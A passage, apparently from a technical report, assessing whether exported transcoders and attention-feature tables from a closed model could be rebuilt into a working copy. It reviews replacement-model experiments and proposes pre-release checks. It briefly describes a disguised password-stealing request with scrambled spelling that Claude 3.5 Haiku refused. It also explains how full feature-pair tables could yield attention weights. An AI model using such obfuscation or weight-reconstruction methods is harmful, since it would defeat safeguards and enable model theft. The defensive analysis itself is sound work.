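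A larger dictionary also allows more specific features, so the same number of them describes a token more fully. If the third and fourth vectors usually occur together, for example, the dictionary has room for one feature that writes both, with a squared length of 22. Three active features then leave out only 3 of the total squared length.

Ameisen and colleagues found this pattern when they scaled their CLTs up from 300,000 features. On the 18-layer model they kept the penalty constant, and error fell while L0 stayed roughly level. On Haiku a constant penalty made L0 rise with CLT size, so they increased the penalty for the larger CLTs, and both error and L0 fell. They also trained the larger CLTs for longer, which accounts for part of the improvement. They aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because earlier trials at that level had produced interpretable graphs. An L0 of several thousand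 would probably have lowered the error, but the graphs would have had too many features per token to read.

Dense MLPs can copy an MLP far more accurately than transcoders, with far fewer parameters. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained ordinary gated MLPs, with no sparsity penalty, to copy one MLP of Gemma 3 4B, using about 330 million tokens. A copy with the same 10,240 neurons as the original had an error of 2.3%. A copy with 1,280 neurons, and so an eighth of the original's parameters, had an error of 15.2%. That is about the same as the Llama transcoder in the first table, which has over fifty times as many parameters as this smaller copy. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different models and layers, but the gap is very large.

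Someone who only wanted to copy an MLP would therefore not train a sparse transcoder. As L0 rises, a transcoder becomes more like a dense copy, so reviewers could measure L0 and reconstruction error inside the enclave before release. They could then ask why a team needs 2,000 active features per layer when 50 would be easier to interpret.

Research often doesn't need the more accurate transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the Qwen transcoders as weak, but Hanna and Ameisen used the Qwen 3 set to study planning. They gave the models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and found features for "accountant" that were active before the model had written "an". When they changed such a feature, they left the original MLP running and added only the effect of the change to its output, so the transcoder's reconstruction error did not enter the result. A replacement model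 would include all of that error because it uses the transcoder's output instead of the MLP's.

### Replacing one MLP at a time

Reconstruction errors of the same size can affect the model's predictions by different amounts. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on predictions more directly. They ran the original model on 3.2 million tokens and recorded its average next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Then they replaced a single MLP with its transcoder, left the rest of the model unchanged and measured the loss again. The rise in loss shows how much the replacement worsens the model's predictions.

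The evaluation compares the model's loss with the transcoder in place against two bounds. The best case is the loss of the unmodified model. The worst case is the loss when the MLP's output is replaced with its mean over the dataset, which carries no information about the token. If the original loss is 3.0, the mean-output loss is 3.5 and the loss with the transcoder is 3.05, the transcoder has preserved 90% of what the layer contributes. If even the mean output barely raises the loss, the model hardly depends on that layer, so a small rise with the transcoder is weak evidence that it reproduces the MLP accurately.

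Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP outputs at a similar L0, on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The gap seemed to widen on the larger models. They chose the learning rate to suit the transcoders, though, so the autoencoders may have been at a disadvantage.

"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" also tested one skill in detail. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, and the MLP at layer 10 contributes much of this ability. The paper replaced that MLP with a transcoder and tested it on 100 such prompts. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the original performance, while doing the same with the MLP's own neurons took many more of them. But even the full transcoder didn't match the original model, and including one feature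 that raised the probability of every year equally caused a sharp drop in performance. A transcoder that works well on average text can therefore still damage a particular skill through a feature it includes.

A rise in loss is hard to interpret by itself. Is 0.1 a lot? One way to answer is to convert it into pretraining compute. Larger training runs produce models with lower loss, and the relationship is regular enough for developers to fit a curve, $L(C)$, that gives the expected loss of a model trained with compute $C$. If substitution raises the loss of a model from $L(C)$ to $L'$, the researcher looks for the smaller amount of compute $C'$ at which

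$$L(C') = L'$$

The ratio $C'/C$ is the fraction of the original compute needed to train a model as good as the damaged one. If loss falls by 0.1 for every tenfold increase in compute, a substitution that raises the loss by 0.1 gives a ratio of one tenth, and one that raises it by 0.03 gives a ratio of about half. Real loss curves flatten as compute grows, so the same rise in loss lowers the ratio more for a frontier model than for a small one.

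OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that passing GPT-4's activations at one site through a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features raised the loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's compute. This roughly tenfold difference in compute is somewhat smaller than the difference between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 2B, since Google used about seventeen times as much compute to pretrain the 9B model.

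The one-tenth figure shouldn't be applied to a set of transcoders. It comes from an autoencoder placed in the residual stream, so everything the model had computed up to that point had to pass through it. A transcoder replaces only one MLP's output and leaves the rest of the stream intact, so a single substitution should degrade the model less. However, a full set makes a substitution at every layer. The figure is a good reason to expect that a modest-looking reconstruction error can badly degrade the model, but it doesn't show how much replacing the MLPs would degrade it.

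### What an average error hides

A transcoder's published average error would hardly change if it missed everything the MLP does on one token in a thousand. Suppose its error is 10% on 999 tokens and 100% on the thousandth, and each token contributes equally to the variance of the true outputs. Its average error is then 10.09%.

Much of a large model's value lies in such tokens. A fact about an obscure chemical or a little-used programming library matters on very few tokens, so a feature for it does almost nothing to lower the average error. The transcoder also has few chances to learn that feature. A phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about three times in the text that Ameisen and colleagues used for their 18-layer model and about sixteen times in the text for Haiku. They call the part of the computation that their features miss "dark matter" and attribute it partly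 to dictionaries too small to hold a feature for every concept the model might know.

Transcoders can learn features for moderately rare patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect common two-word phrases, such as "social security", that occur at least three times per million tokens. For about three-quarters of 1,500 phrases, the transcoder feature they selected was most active on text containing the phrase, while single neurons almost never met this standard. The results depended heavily on the training method. On Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder met the standard for 2.6% of phrases, compared with 21.7% for one trained with a modified loss. These phrases are also far more frequent than most of the specialised facts that make a frontier model valuable.

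Even a transcoder with zero error on its training text could be inaccurate on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt asks for an office macro that finds and steals passwords, but scrambled spelling and random capitals disguise most of the request. Haiku refuses. In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error terms, so the CLT captures almost none of the MLP processing of those words that leads to the refusal. Features related to refusal are active at the end of the prompt, but the researchers can't trace what activates them.

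They chose this prompt to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen, but it does show that a single prompt can be much worse than the 21.7% average. Without the error terms, a replacement model would lose nearly everything that Haiku's MLPs contribute on those words. It might miss the harmful meaning and comply, or fail to understand the request at all. The graph doesn't show which.

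A low average reconstruction error is not sufficient for a good copy, and it isn't necessary either, because the average counts differences in the output that later layers never use. The pruned MLPs with one fitted matrix had a higher reconstruction error than the transcoders, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found that models built from the pruned MLPs had next-token probabilities closer to the original's.

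### Mixture-of-experts models

All the measurements so far come from dense models or from Haiku, whose design Anthropic hasn't published. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that most open frontier models now work this way. If closed frontier models do too, the figures for dense models may be too optimistic for them.

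Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B's MLP layers are difficult to reproduce because they have so many neurons. Each layer has 256 experts of 512 neurons, plus a shared expert of the same size that processes every token, for a total of 131,584 neurons. The router activates eight experts for each token, so including the shared expert, a token uses only 4,608 neurons, or 3.5%. A transcoder with 262,144 features is 28 times as wide as an MLP layer in Gemma 2 2B, but only twice as wide as one in Qwen. The transcoder also has to learn how the router selects experts, in addition to what each expert does.

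Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder of this kind on layer 26 of the Qwen model and found that only 25.6% of the layer's neurons had a closely matching feature. Starting the training from the neurons' own directions raised this to 44.0%. These percentages measure matches in weights, not output error, and a transcoder can approximate a neuron's effect by combining other features. Still, the transcoder had two features for every neuron, so a perfect learner could have represented them all. Because training favoured the most frequently active neurons, those without a match were disproportionately ones the model rarely uses.

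Rarely used neurons may matter less than their number suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced the computation in another mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, on 23 short prompts. In most layers, the shared expert influenced the output at least as much as all the routed experts together, although it has only about 2% of the neurons. A transcoder that imitated the shared expert well and the routed experts badly might therefore do better than expected on common text. They warn that this imbalance may be partly an artefact of how their tracing graphs assign influence, and 23 short prompts would use little of the specialised knowledge that routed experts might hold.

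They advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models. For example, a 35-billion-parameter model with 40 layers and 131,584 neurons per layer would need about 526,000 features per layer. With encoder and decoder vectors of 2,048 numbers each, a set of per-layer transcoders would have about 86 billion parameters. A CLT of the same width would have about twenty times as many decoder parameters as the per-layer set.

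Researchers who study such a model might therefore analyse its own neurons instead of transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider neurons a better basis for interpretability than most of the field assumes. This approach would work well inside the enclave, but exporting the neurons would mean exporting their weights, which are the closed model's weights under any definition.

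## What happens when every MLP is replaced at once

A replacement model is a harder test than any single-layer measurement, because errors can build up from layer to layer. It is also the closest published test of how well a transcoder set works as a copy, but it overstates the set's performance because it uses the original model's attention weights and embeddings, which an export would leave out.

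### The 50% result

In the best-known experiment, Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in their 18-layer research model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, which has 10 million features. The replacement model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of the test tokens.

The researchers sampled test prompts from an open dataset that resembles pretraining text. To filter out "boring" tokens, they kept only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The paper's introduction reports a match in about 50% of cases without mentioning either condition, so a reader could easily mistake this for the agreement rate on all text.

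The two conditions probably bias the figure in opposite directions. Excluding tokens that the original predicts with high confidence lowers it, because these tokens tend to be easy, like the second half of a famous name, and the replacement model would match most of them. Excluding tokens that the original gets wrong raises it, because several continuations are often plausible there and a small error can change which one ranks first.

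Here is an imaginary breakdown of ordinary text, in which only the 50% is a measured number:

| Tokens | Share of text | Agreement | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original is at least 80% confident | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Original is less confident, but correct | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Original is less confident, and wrong | 35% | 35% | 12.25% |
| All tokens | 100% | | about 63% |

Easy tokens are common in most text, so agreement on all text should be higher than 50%. But most of the increase would come from tokens that a much weaker language model would also get right, so the higher figure would be weak evidence that the replacement has kept what makes the original valuable.

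The original was correct on every test token, so the replacement's agreement with it is the same as the replacement's accuracy. The original scores 100% by construction, and the replacement scores 50%. This comparison favors the original because it leaves out tokens that only the replacement would get right, so the scores don't show that the replacement is half as good. If two equally capable models each got 60% of uncertain tokens right, independently of each other, the second would score only 60% on the tokens the first got right. A score of 50% is therefore consistent with a replacement that is only somewhat worse than the original or one that is much worse. The replacement's average next-token loss on ordinary text would help distinguish these cases, and a developer could convert that loss into an equivalent amount of pretraining compute.

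Ameisen and colleagues also tested per-layer transcoders, measuring size by the total number of features across all layers. CLTs matched the original model more often, and agreement improved with scale. For a third comparison, they kept the original MLPs but set every neuron below a threshold to zero. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, these neurons did worse than transcoders on both reconstruction error and KL divergence.

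The advantage of CLTs matters for exports because a visiting team is more likely to train per-layer transcoders, which we should expect to reach less than 50% agreement for the same model and number of features. The 50% figure also shouldn't be applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku's largest CLT had nearly twice the reconstruction error of the CLT in this test, which suggests lower agreement, but there is no reliable way to calculate agreement from reconstruction error.

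### Why errors build up

In a replacement model, each transcoder after the first receives slightly wrong inputs, of a kind it was not trained on. Its output contains its usual error plus a further error from the wrong input, and both carry into later layers.

A simple recursion shows how much depends on what each layer does with the error it inherits. Let $E_\ell$ be the total error after layer $\ell$, starting from zero. Each layer multiplies the inherited error by $g$ and adds one unit of its own:

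$$E_\ell = g\,E_{\ell-1} + 1$$

The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, and Gemma 3 27B has 62.

| Multiplier $g$ | Total error after 17 layers | Total error after 62 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 8 | about 10 |
| 1.0 | 17 | 62 |
| 1.1 | about 40 | about 3,700 |

These multipliers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Real errors are vectors, so they can partly cancel, and seventeen perpendicular errors of equal size add up to only about four times the length of one. Still, the table shows why depth matters and why a small difference in how layers respond to errors could decide whether a large model still works after replacement.

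One reason to expect replacement errors to be amplified is that sparse features switch on and off abruptly. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1.0, and its encoder gives 1.05 on the original residual stream. If errors from earlier layers lower that to 0.95, JumpReLU sets the activation to zero. A change of 0.1 in the feature's input has changed its activation by 1.05, and the feature no longer contributes to the output. Errors can also switch on a feature that should be off. The same shift would only slightly change the output of an ordinary MLP with a smooth activation function.

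Errors also spread through attention, because an error in one layer can make a later head read from the wrong position. In the earlier example, "The capital of France is", a head has to move information from "France" to the last token. If it reads mostly from "capital" instead, later transcoders receive the wrong input, and even a perfect copy of an MLP would give the wrong output.

A CLT has some protection against this. Its prediction at layer 17 includes contributions from features that read the residual stream at layer 2 or 3, before much error has accumulated. That may be part of why CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders in the language-model test, though experiments on images show that they don't always do better.

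### Protein models with attention held fixed

*Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (Tsui, Talreja and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much of the damage passes through attention. The paper studies ESM2-8M, a six-layer model with 8 million parameters that reads proteins as sequences of amino acid tokens. The CLT has 3,200 features per layer, 16 of which are active for each amino acid.

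They first trained small prediction models, called probes, on the output of the original model's last MLP, then gave the same probes the output of the model with every MLP replaced. If the two outputs were interchangeable, the probes would do equally well on both. One set of probes was trained to recognise protein families, and another to predict how mutations change a protein's function, using laboratory measurements from 12 experiments.

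| Source of the last MLP output | Family recognition (F1) | Function prediction (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| CLT replacement | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Per-layer replacement | 0.50 | 0.38 |

F1 combines false alarms and misses into one score, and 1 is perfect. The CLT replacement recovered 89% of the original model's F1 on families and 82% on function. The per-layer set recovered only about 54% on families and 76% on function.

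These figures come from a favourable setup. At each layer, Tsui and colleagues added the attention output that the original model had computed for that protein, so transcoder errors couldn't affect what attention moved between positions. They also tried the full replacement, in which attention works from the altered residual stream, and report that performance fell substantially as reconstruction errors compounded. A recipient analysing a new protein would have to use the full replacement, because getting the original attention outputs for that protein requires running the original model.

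In an even easier setup, every encoder received the original model's residual stream, and the CLT had to predict only the last MLP's output. Performance was best in this setup, where no error could travel between layers, worse when errors could travel through the residual stream, and worst when they could also change the attention. This ranking is what one would expect if errors accumulate between layers.

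A recovered score can also hide differences in behaviour. On protein families where the original's F1 was below 0.5, the replacement with all its features averaged 0.40, against 0.39 for the original. Tsui and colleagues suggest that the sparse features filter out noise. That may be right, but a more ordinary explanation is that they selected these families because the original had done badly on them, so a different model could match or beat it partly by luck. In either case, the replacement gets a similar score by answering some questions differently, which matters much more if it has to be faithful to the original than if it only has to be useful.

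### Vision models and the cost of replacing early layers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process each patch as a token. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced MLPs in two 12-layer versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* As in the language-model test, they let attention run on the altered residual stream and let errors compound, so this is a full replacement.

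CLIP classifies an image by finding the class name whose text representation is closest to the image's. The table gives the percentage of images that CLIP ViT-B/32 classifies correctly in two datasets of 100 classes each.

| MLPs replaced | ImageNet-100, per-layer | ImageNet-100, CLT | CIFAR-100, per-layer | CIFAR-100, CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.42 | 80.42 | 61.65 | 61.65 |
| Last 2 | 80.74 | 80.58 | 61.48 | 61.20 |
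| Last 5 | 80.02 | 80.44 | 61.10 | 62.08 |
| Last 9 | 76.54 | 75.36 | 56.16 | 54.84 |
| All 12 | 70.10 | 68.90 | 53.89 | 51.12 |

Replacing the last five MLPs made almost no difference, but replacing all of them with the CLT lowered performance by about 11 percentage points on each set. The per-layer transcoders did slightly better than the CLT when every MLP was replaced, the opposite of what Ameisen and colleagues found on text.

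Errors in individual layers don't easily explain this pattern. On CIFAR-100, the CLT reconstructed the first layers and the last almost perfectly and did worst around the eighth to tenth layers, where its error reached about 14%. Yet the researchers could replace the last five layers, including these, without losing accuracy. Extending the replacement from the last nine layers to all twelve added only the first three, which the CLT reconstructs well, but accuracy fell by another 3.7 points. An early error has more layers in which to grow, and attention has more chances to spread it between patches.

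In another test, Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs only at the summary token, from which CLIP takes its final representation of the image, and left them running normally on the patches. With the same kind of transcoder on ViT-B/32, accuracy stayed within about half a point of the original, even with all 12 layers replaced. Most of the accuracy lost in the full replacement therefore comes from errors at the patches, which reach the summary token through attention.

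The other version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, uses smaller patches and was easier to copy. Replacing all its MLPs with a JumpReLU CLT lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 only from 84.34% to 83.12%. A different activation rule, which keeps the largest activations whether positive or negative, lowered it to 70.78%. So a full replacement can nearly match the original on a task, but whether it does depends partly on details other than the transcoder's size, such as its activation rule.

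A large language model probably would not do as well. The researchers trained a separate CLT for each set of images, so each CLT had a narrow range of inputs to cover. The classifier also chose among only 100 class names, and a moderate error in its final representation often leaves the closest name unchanged. The CLTs in the table were also less sparse, with 128 active features at each of 12 layers, or 1,536 per token, compared with 88 for the language-model CLT that reached 50% agreement.

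Image generators would be a more demanding test because they produce a whole image by running the same network several times, so an error in the first pass would change the input to the next. *DifFRACT* trains transcoders for such a model, FLUX.1[schnell], but its experiments don't test full replacement. The case studies use transcoders for 16 of the model's 57 blocks. When the researchers change a feature, they use a transcoder only for the MLP that contains it and run every other MLP unchanged. The resulting images show what individual features do, but not how FLUX would perform with all its MLPs replaced.

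### Lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a better replacement

A transcoder with lower reconstruction error can be a worse replacement for an MLP, because later layers don't use every part of the MLP's output equally. Suppose an MLP outputs two numbers and later layers use only the first. One transcoder gets the second number wrong by 1, for a squared error of 1, and the model's answer doesn't change. Another gets the first number wrong by 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25, and the answer changes.

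The CLIP results also show that CLTs with similar reconstruction error can perform differently once every MLP is replaced. For ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, the JumpReLU CLT and one that keeps the 128 largest positive activations had practically the same average reconstruction error, about 6.3%. With all MLPs replaced, the JumpReLU CLT scored 62.45% and the other 58.82%, compared with 65.97% for the original model.

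Shabalin and Piotrowski found a larger split in language models, using their pruned MLPs, which keep only the most active neurons for each token. On Gemma 3 4B, pruning alone failed badly, with a high KL divergence and a reconstruction error above 100%. They then trained one matrix per layer to correct the pruned output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b$$

Here $y$ is the output of the pruned MLP. With this correction, the KL divergence fell below that of the open transcoders for the same model, even though the reconstruction error was higher. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same pattern in the other models they tested, and conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

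The comparison between neurons and transcoders isn't quite even. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction to reduce both reconstruction error and KL divergence from the original model, while the standard transcoder loss includes only reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. Training directly on the quantity the test measures gives the neurons an advantage. The correction is also a dense matrix, and the 34 matrices for Gemma 3 4B have about 223 million parameters in total. A fairer test would give the transcoders the same kind of correction and training, which might reduce the gap or reverse it.

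Comparing the pruned models with each other avoids this problem. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a second matrix, which reads the layer's input directly, reconstruction error fell further but KL divergence did not improve. Both versions used the same two training objectives, so a difference in objectives can't explain why only reconstruction error improved.

The design of the original model also affects the result. Gemma 3 normalises the output of each MLP before adding it to the residual stream, which most models don't do. Shabalin and Piotrowski link this to Gemma 3's transcoders having a higher KL divergence than those for Llama and Qwen at a similar L0. A KL divergence threshold that suits one model family might therefore be too strict or too lenient for another.

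Before deciding whether to export the transcoders, reviewers should run the replacement model inside the enclave and measure its outputs rather than rely on published reconstruction errors. Those errors are especially likely to be misleading if the transcoders were trained on the model's final probabilities.

Interpretability papers report a confusingly named "replacement score" for attribution graphs, which reflects how much of the influence in a graph passes through features rather than error terms. It applies to local replacement models, which match the original model exactly whatever the score. Around the L0 values researchers typically use for graphs, from 10 to 100, Gemma's transcoders had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons, even though the corrected neurons made the better replacement model by KL divergence. A high replacement score is a reason to trust a graph more, but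 it doesn't establish that the transcoders could run without the original MLPs.

### From next tokens to long outputs

The language-model results so far come from comparing next-token predictions on existing text, so a wrong prediction by the replacement doesn't change the input for later tokens. When a model generates text, each token it writes becomes part of its input, and one mistake can lead to others. Errors can then compound across the text as well as across layers.

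KL divergence makes it possible to say exactly how differences add up. For text that the original model writes, the KL divergence over a whole sequence of $T$ tokens is the sum of the average divergences at each token:

$$\text{KL}_{\text{sequence}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}_t\big]$$

If the average is 0.1 per token, the total over 500 tokens is 50, and the original would typically give its own text a probability around $e^{50}$ times as high as the replacement would. Two models with similar distributions over single tokens can therefore have very different distributions over a page of text.

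Disagreement with the original model's tokens doesn't show that the replacement writes worse text. A replacement that begins an answer with "The result is" when the original would have written "We get" disagrees from the first token but may be just as useful. A harmless synonym and a wrong digit both count equally as mismatches. Someone who steals a model mostly cares whether its answers are good, and exact wording matters only for a few purposes, such as predicting what the original will do on a particular prompt.

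How much of the model's capability survives depends more on the tokens where a mistake would spoil the answer than on the others. Suppose a mathematical solution has 20 such tokens, and the replacement gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the rest. If that probability is 99%, it completes the solution about 82% of the time, but at 90% it does so only about 12% of the time. A replacement that seems to do almost as well as the original model on short answers could therefore fail most long tasks.

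But low reliability offers less protection than it might seem to when answers can be checked automatically, for example by running a program against tests. Recipients can then let the model try again, so a 12% success rate may be enough for them. If attempts were independent, 20 tries would give at least one correct solution more than 90% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a replacement that has lost a piece of knowledge will lack it on every try. The calculation also ignores that a model can correct its own errors.

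Before approving an export, a developer could run the original and replacement models on the same benchmarks in programming, mathematics and science. These would measure the effects directly, which next-token agreement and KL divergence can't do. The comparison should include long tasks and repeated attempts, because a multiple-choice test would miss most of the damage that accumulates as the model writes. It should also include a smaller public model. If the fully replaced model scores below the public one, even with the original attention weights, the transcoder set gives a recipient little general capability that they couldn't already download, though it might preserve some specialised skill that the public model lacks.

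## What the model loses without its attention weights

All the replacement experiments so far relied on the original model's attention layers, which a set of transcoders does not include. We can work out what a recipient would have without the attention layers before looking at any experiment.

### One token at a time

MLP layers and transcoders both work on one token position at a time. A cross-layer transcoder feature writes to later layers, but only at the position it reads from.

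Suppose the recipient has everything except attention: transcoders with no error at all, the token embeddings and the normalisation parameters. Leaving normalisation out of the notation, their model computes

$$x_t^{1} = E(w_t), \qquad x_t^{\ell+1} = x_t^{\ell} + \text{TC}^{\ell}(x_t^{\ell})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, $E(w_t)$ is its embedding, and $x_t^{\ell}$ is the residual stream entering block $\ell$. The starting vector depends only on $w_t$. Each step uses only earlier results at the same position, so the final prediction also depends only on $w_t$.

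The prompts "The capital of France is", "The capital of Japan is" and "My sister's name is" all end with the token "is", so the recipient's model would make the same prediction for all three. At best, it could predict the tokens that most often follow "is" in ordinary text, such as "a", "the" and "not", with "Paris" ranked far lower.

Without attention, the model would amount to a table with one row of next-token probabilities for each token in the vocabulary, or 256,128 rows for Gemma 2 2B. Anyone can make such a table by counting pairs of neighbouring tokens in public text, and the result would probably be better. The original MLPs were trained on residual streams that attention had already changed, so even a perfect copy would receive inputs that the MLPs rarely or never received in training.

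Some obvious substitutes for the missing attention layers don't restore information about the other words in the prompt. The recipient could add each attention layer's average output, but that average is the same for every prompt. They could let each position attend only to itself, but that also leaves out the other words. Models such as GPT-2 add a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer, so their predictions could also depend on whether "is" came fifth or fiftieth, but not on whether "France" came before it.

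An exported set of transcoders, however large or accurate, can only become a working language model if attention comes from somewhere else.

### Where a head reads and what it copies

For one attention head, with $d$ numbers in each query and key, the computation is

$$A_{t,s} = \text{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{out}_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

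The query-key half of the head, the matrix $W_{QK}$, scores every earlier position $s$ from the residual streams at $s$ and $t$. Softmax turns the scores into the attention pattern, positive weights that add up to one. The output-value half is the matrix $W_{OV}$.

Suppose a head at "is" gives "France" a score of 3, "capital" a score of 1, and the other three tokens, including "is" itself, a score of 0. Softmax gives "France" about 78% of the weight, "capital" about 11% and the others about 4% each. Most of what the head adds at "is" therefore comes from the position of "France", and a later MLP or transcoder can use that information to promote "Paris".

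The query-key weights are a small part of a model, with about 184 million parameters in Gemma 2 2B, or 7% of the total. Without them, a recipient who had obtained the output-value weights might let every head read equally from all earlier positions. In the first block, the last position would then receive the same mixture from "The dog chased the cat and" as from "The cat chased the dog and", which contain the same words.

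### What an attribution graph takes as given

An attribution graph includes the effect of the output-value weights but treats the attention pattern as fixed. Dunefsky and colleagues give the formula for the contribution that one head carries from position $s$ to a later transcoder feature at position $t$:

$$A_{t,s}\,\big(f_{\text{enc}}^{\top}\, W_{OV}\, x_s\big)$$

The vector $f_{\text{enc}}$ is the later feature's encoder vector. The researcher takes $A_{t,s}$ from the original model's run on the prompt. In the example above, suppose a "France" feature has an activation of 2. Suppose also that its decoder vector, after passing through the output-value weights, has a dot product of 1.5 with the encoder vector of a "say Paris" feature. The contribution is then 0.78 × 2 × 1.5, or about 2.3. If the head had given "France" only 4% of its weight, the contribution would have been 0.12. The graph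 doesn't show why the head gave "France" 78%.

Freezing the attention patterns keeps the input to each feature a simple sum of contributions, and Hanna and Ameisen still did it in 2026. But it also means that a token can matter a great deal and hardly appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues had their 18-layer model complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" from a prompt that already supplied the N. The word "National" had almost no influence on the answer in the graph, and they suspect that it works mainly by changing which tokens the model attends to.

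### A repeated name and a multiple-choice question

Ameisen and colleagues describe two prompts where freezing the attention patterns hides the main step. One is the Aunt Sally prompt, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues with "Sally". In the graph, features that detect the token "Sally" feed features that promote "Sally" as the next word. Some of the detecting features also raise the probability of "Sally" directly.

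The transcoder features explain how the model recognises the name and how it outputs it, but not why the last position read from "Sally" rather than from "visiting" or "sad". That choice comes from the query-key half of an induction head. For the last position's query to match the key at "Sally", the "Sally" position must already carry the information that "Aunt" came just before it, which another attention head has to supply.

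Two-layer models with attention and no MLPs can complete this pattern. Transcoders would have nothing to replace in such a model, so the ability can't depend on what transcoders copy. The ability matters because the model needs something like it whenever it reuses a variable name from earlier in a program or a customer's name from earlier in a letter.

The multiple-choice case also involves stored knowledge. The model has to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answers B. The graph contains a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" and one that promotes "B" as the answer, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

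Looking further, the researchers found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features affect the answer. The researchers suspect that attention uses them to find the right option, though they acknowledge that this involves a good deal of conjecture. Alternatively, the model may mark "B" and "1945" as belonging together, so that an attention head can attend directly to the letter.

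A recipient of the transcoders would have the features for a correct option and the features for saying "B", but not the attention weights that connect them across positions. The correct-option features would not work properly either, because whether an option such as "1945" is correct depends on the question, and attention has to move information about the question to the option's position.

Nobody has measured how often attention performs the main step in a model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this happens on a wide variety of prompts, and they found many cases in which it made their graphs "essentially useless". They mostly chose case studies where this was less of a problem, so published graphs probably overstate how much transcoder features can explain without attention.

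### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Anthropic later worked on this gap. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and add the result to attribution graphs.

The query-key formula shows why the explanation involves pairs. Suppose the residual stream at the reading position is a sum of feature vectors $d_i$ with activations $a_i$, and the stream at the other position is a sum of vectors $d'_j$ with activations $b_j$. Apart from the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the score is

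$$x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d'_j\big)$$

Each term measures how much a pair of features, one at the reading position and one at the other position, raises or lowers the attention between the two positions. In the Aunt Sally prompt, an important pair might be "this token is Aunt" and "the previous token was Aunt". The number of pairs is a problem because 100 features at each position make 10,000 pairs for one head, and Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads.

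Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote in a joint report by several laboratories that nobody had yet reproduced the attention extension on open models. Other methods have appeared since. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space shared by queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, including parts for semantic categories and for binding, the kind of marking that might link "B" to "1945". It also calculates how much of each attention score these parts leave unexplained.

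*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) first trains GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections have no effect, then traces it with CLTs. Over ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the ordinary one to account for 90% of the attribution. This makes the model easier to study inside an enclave, but exporting the retrained attention weights would still mean exporting model weights.

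Exporting enough feature-pair scores carries a similar risk. The term in brackets above is a fixed number for each head and pair of features, so a recipient with the decoder vectors and a complete table of these numbers can solve for $W_{QK}$. For Gemma 2 2B, 2,304 independent feature vectors on each side would be enough, which is about 5.3 million products per head. Gemma adjusts the scores for the distance between tokens, so each table would give the matrix for only one distance. Reviewers could reasonably allow a short list of important pairs from a few prompts and treat a full table as attention weights.

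### Sparse replacements for attention

Researchers disagree about how much need there is to replace attention layers with sparse components, as transcoders do for MLPs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that people can usually interpret an attention layer directly, because it computes a relation between tokens. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2, which failed for more than 90% of them. Heads may be hard to interpret because they do several unrelated jobs or share one job with other heads.

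He and colleagues' replacement, Lorsa (short for low-rank sparse attention), splits each attention layer into thousands of small heads. Each one reads a single number from every position and writes in a single direction:

$$z_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\,(w_v \cdot x_s), \qquad \text{out}_t = z_t\, w_o$$

The vector $w_v$ determines what the head reads and $w_o$ determines what it writes. At each token, Lorsa keeps only the heads with the largest values of $z_t$ and adds up their outputs. Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the original attention layer's output, as transcoder training does for an MLP. He et al. trained Lorsa on every layer of two open models.

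| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
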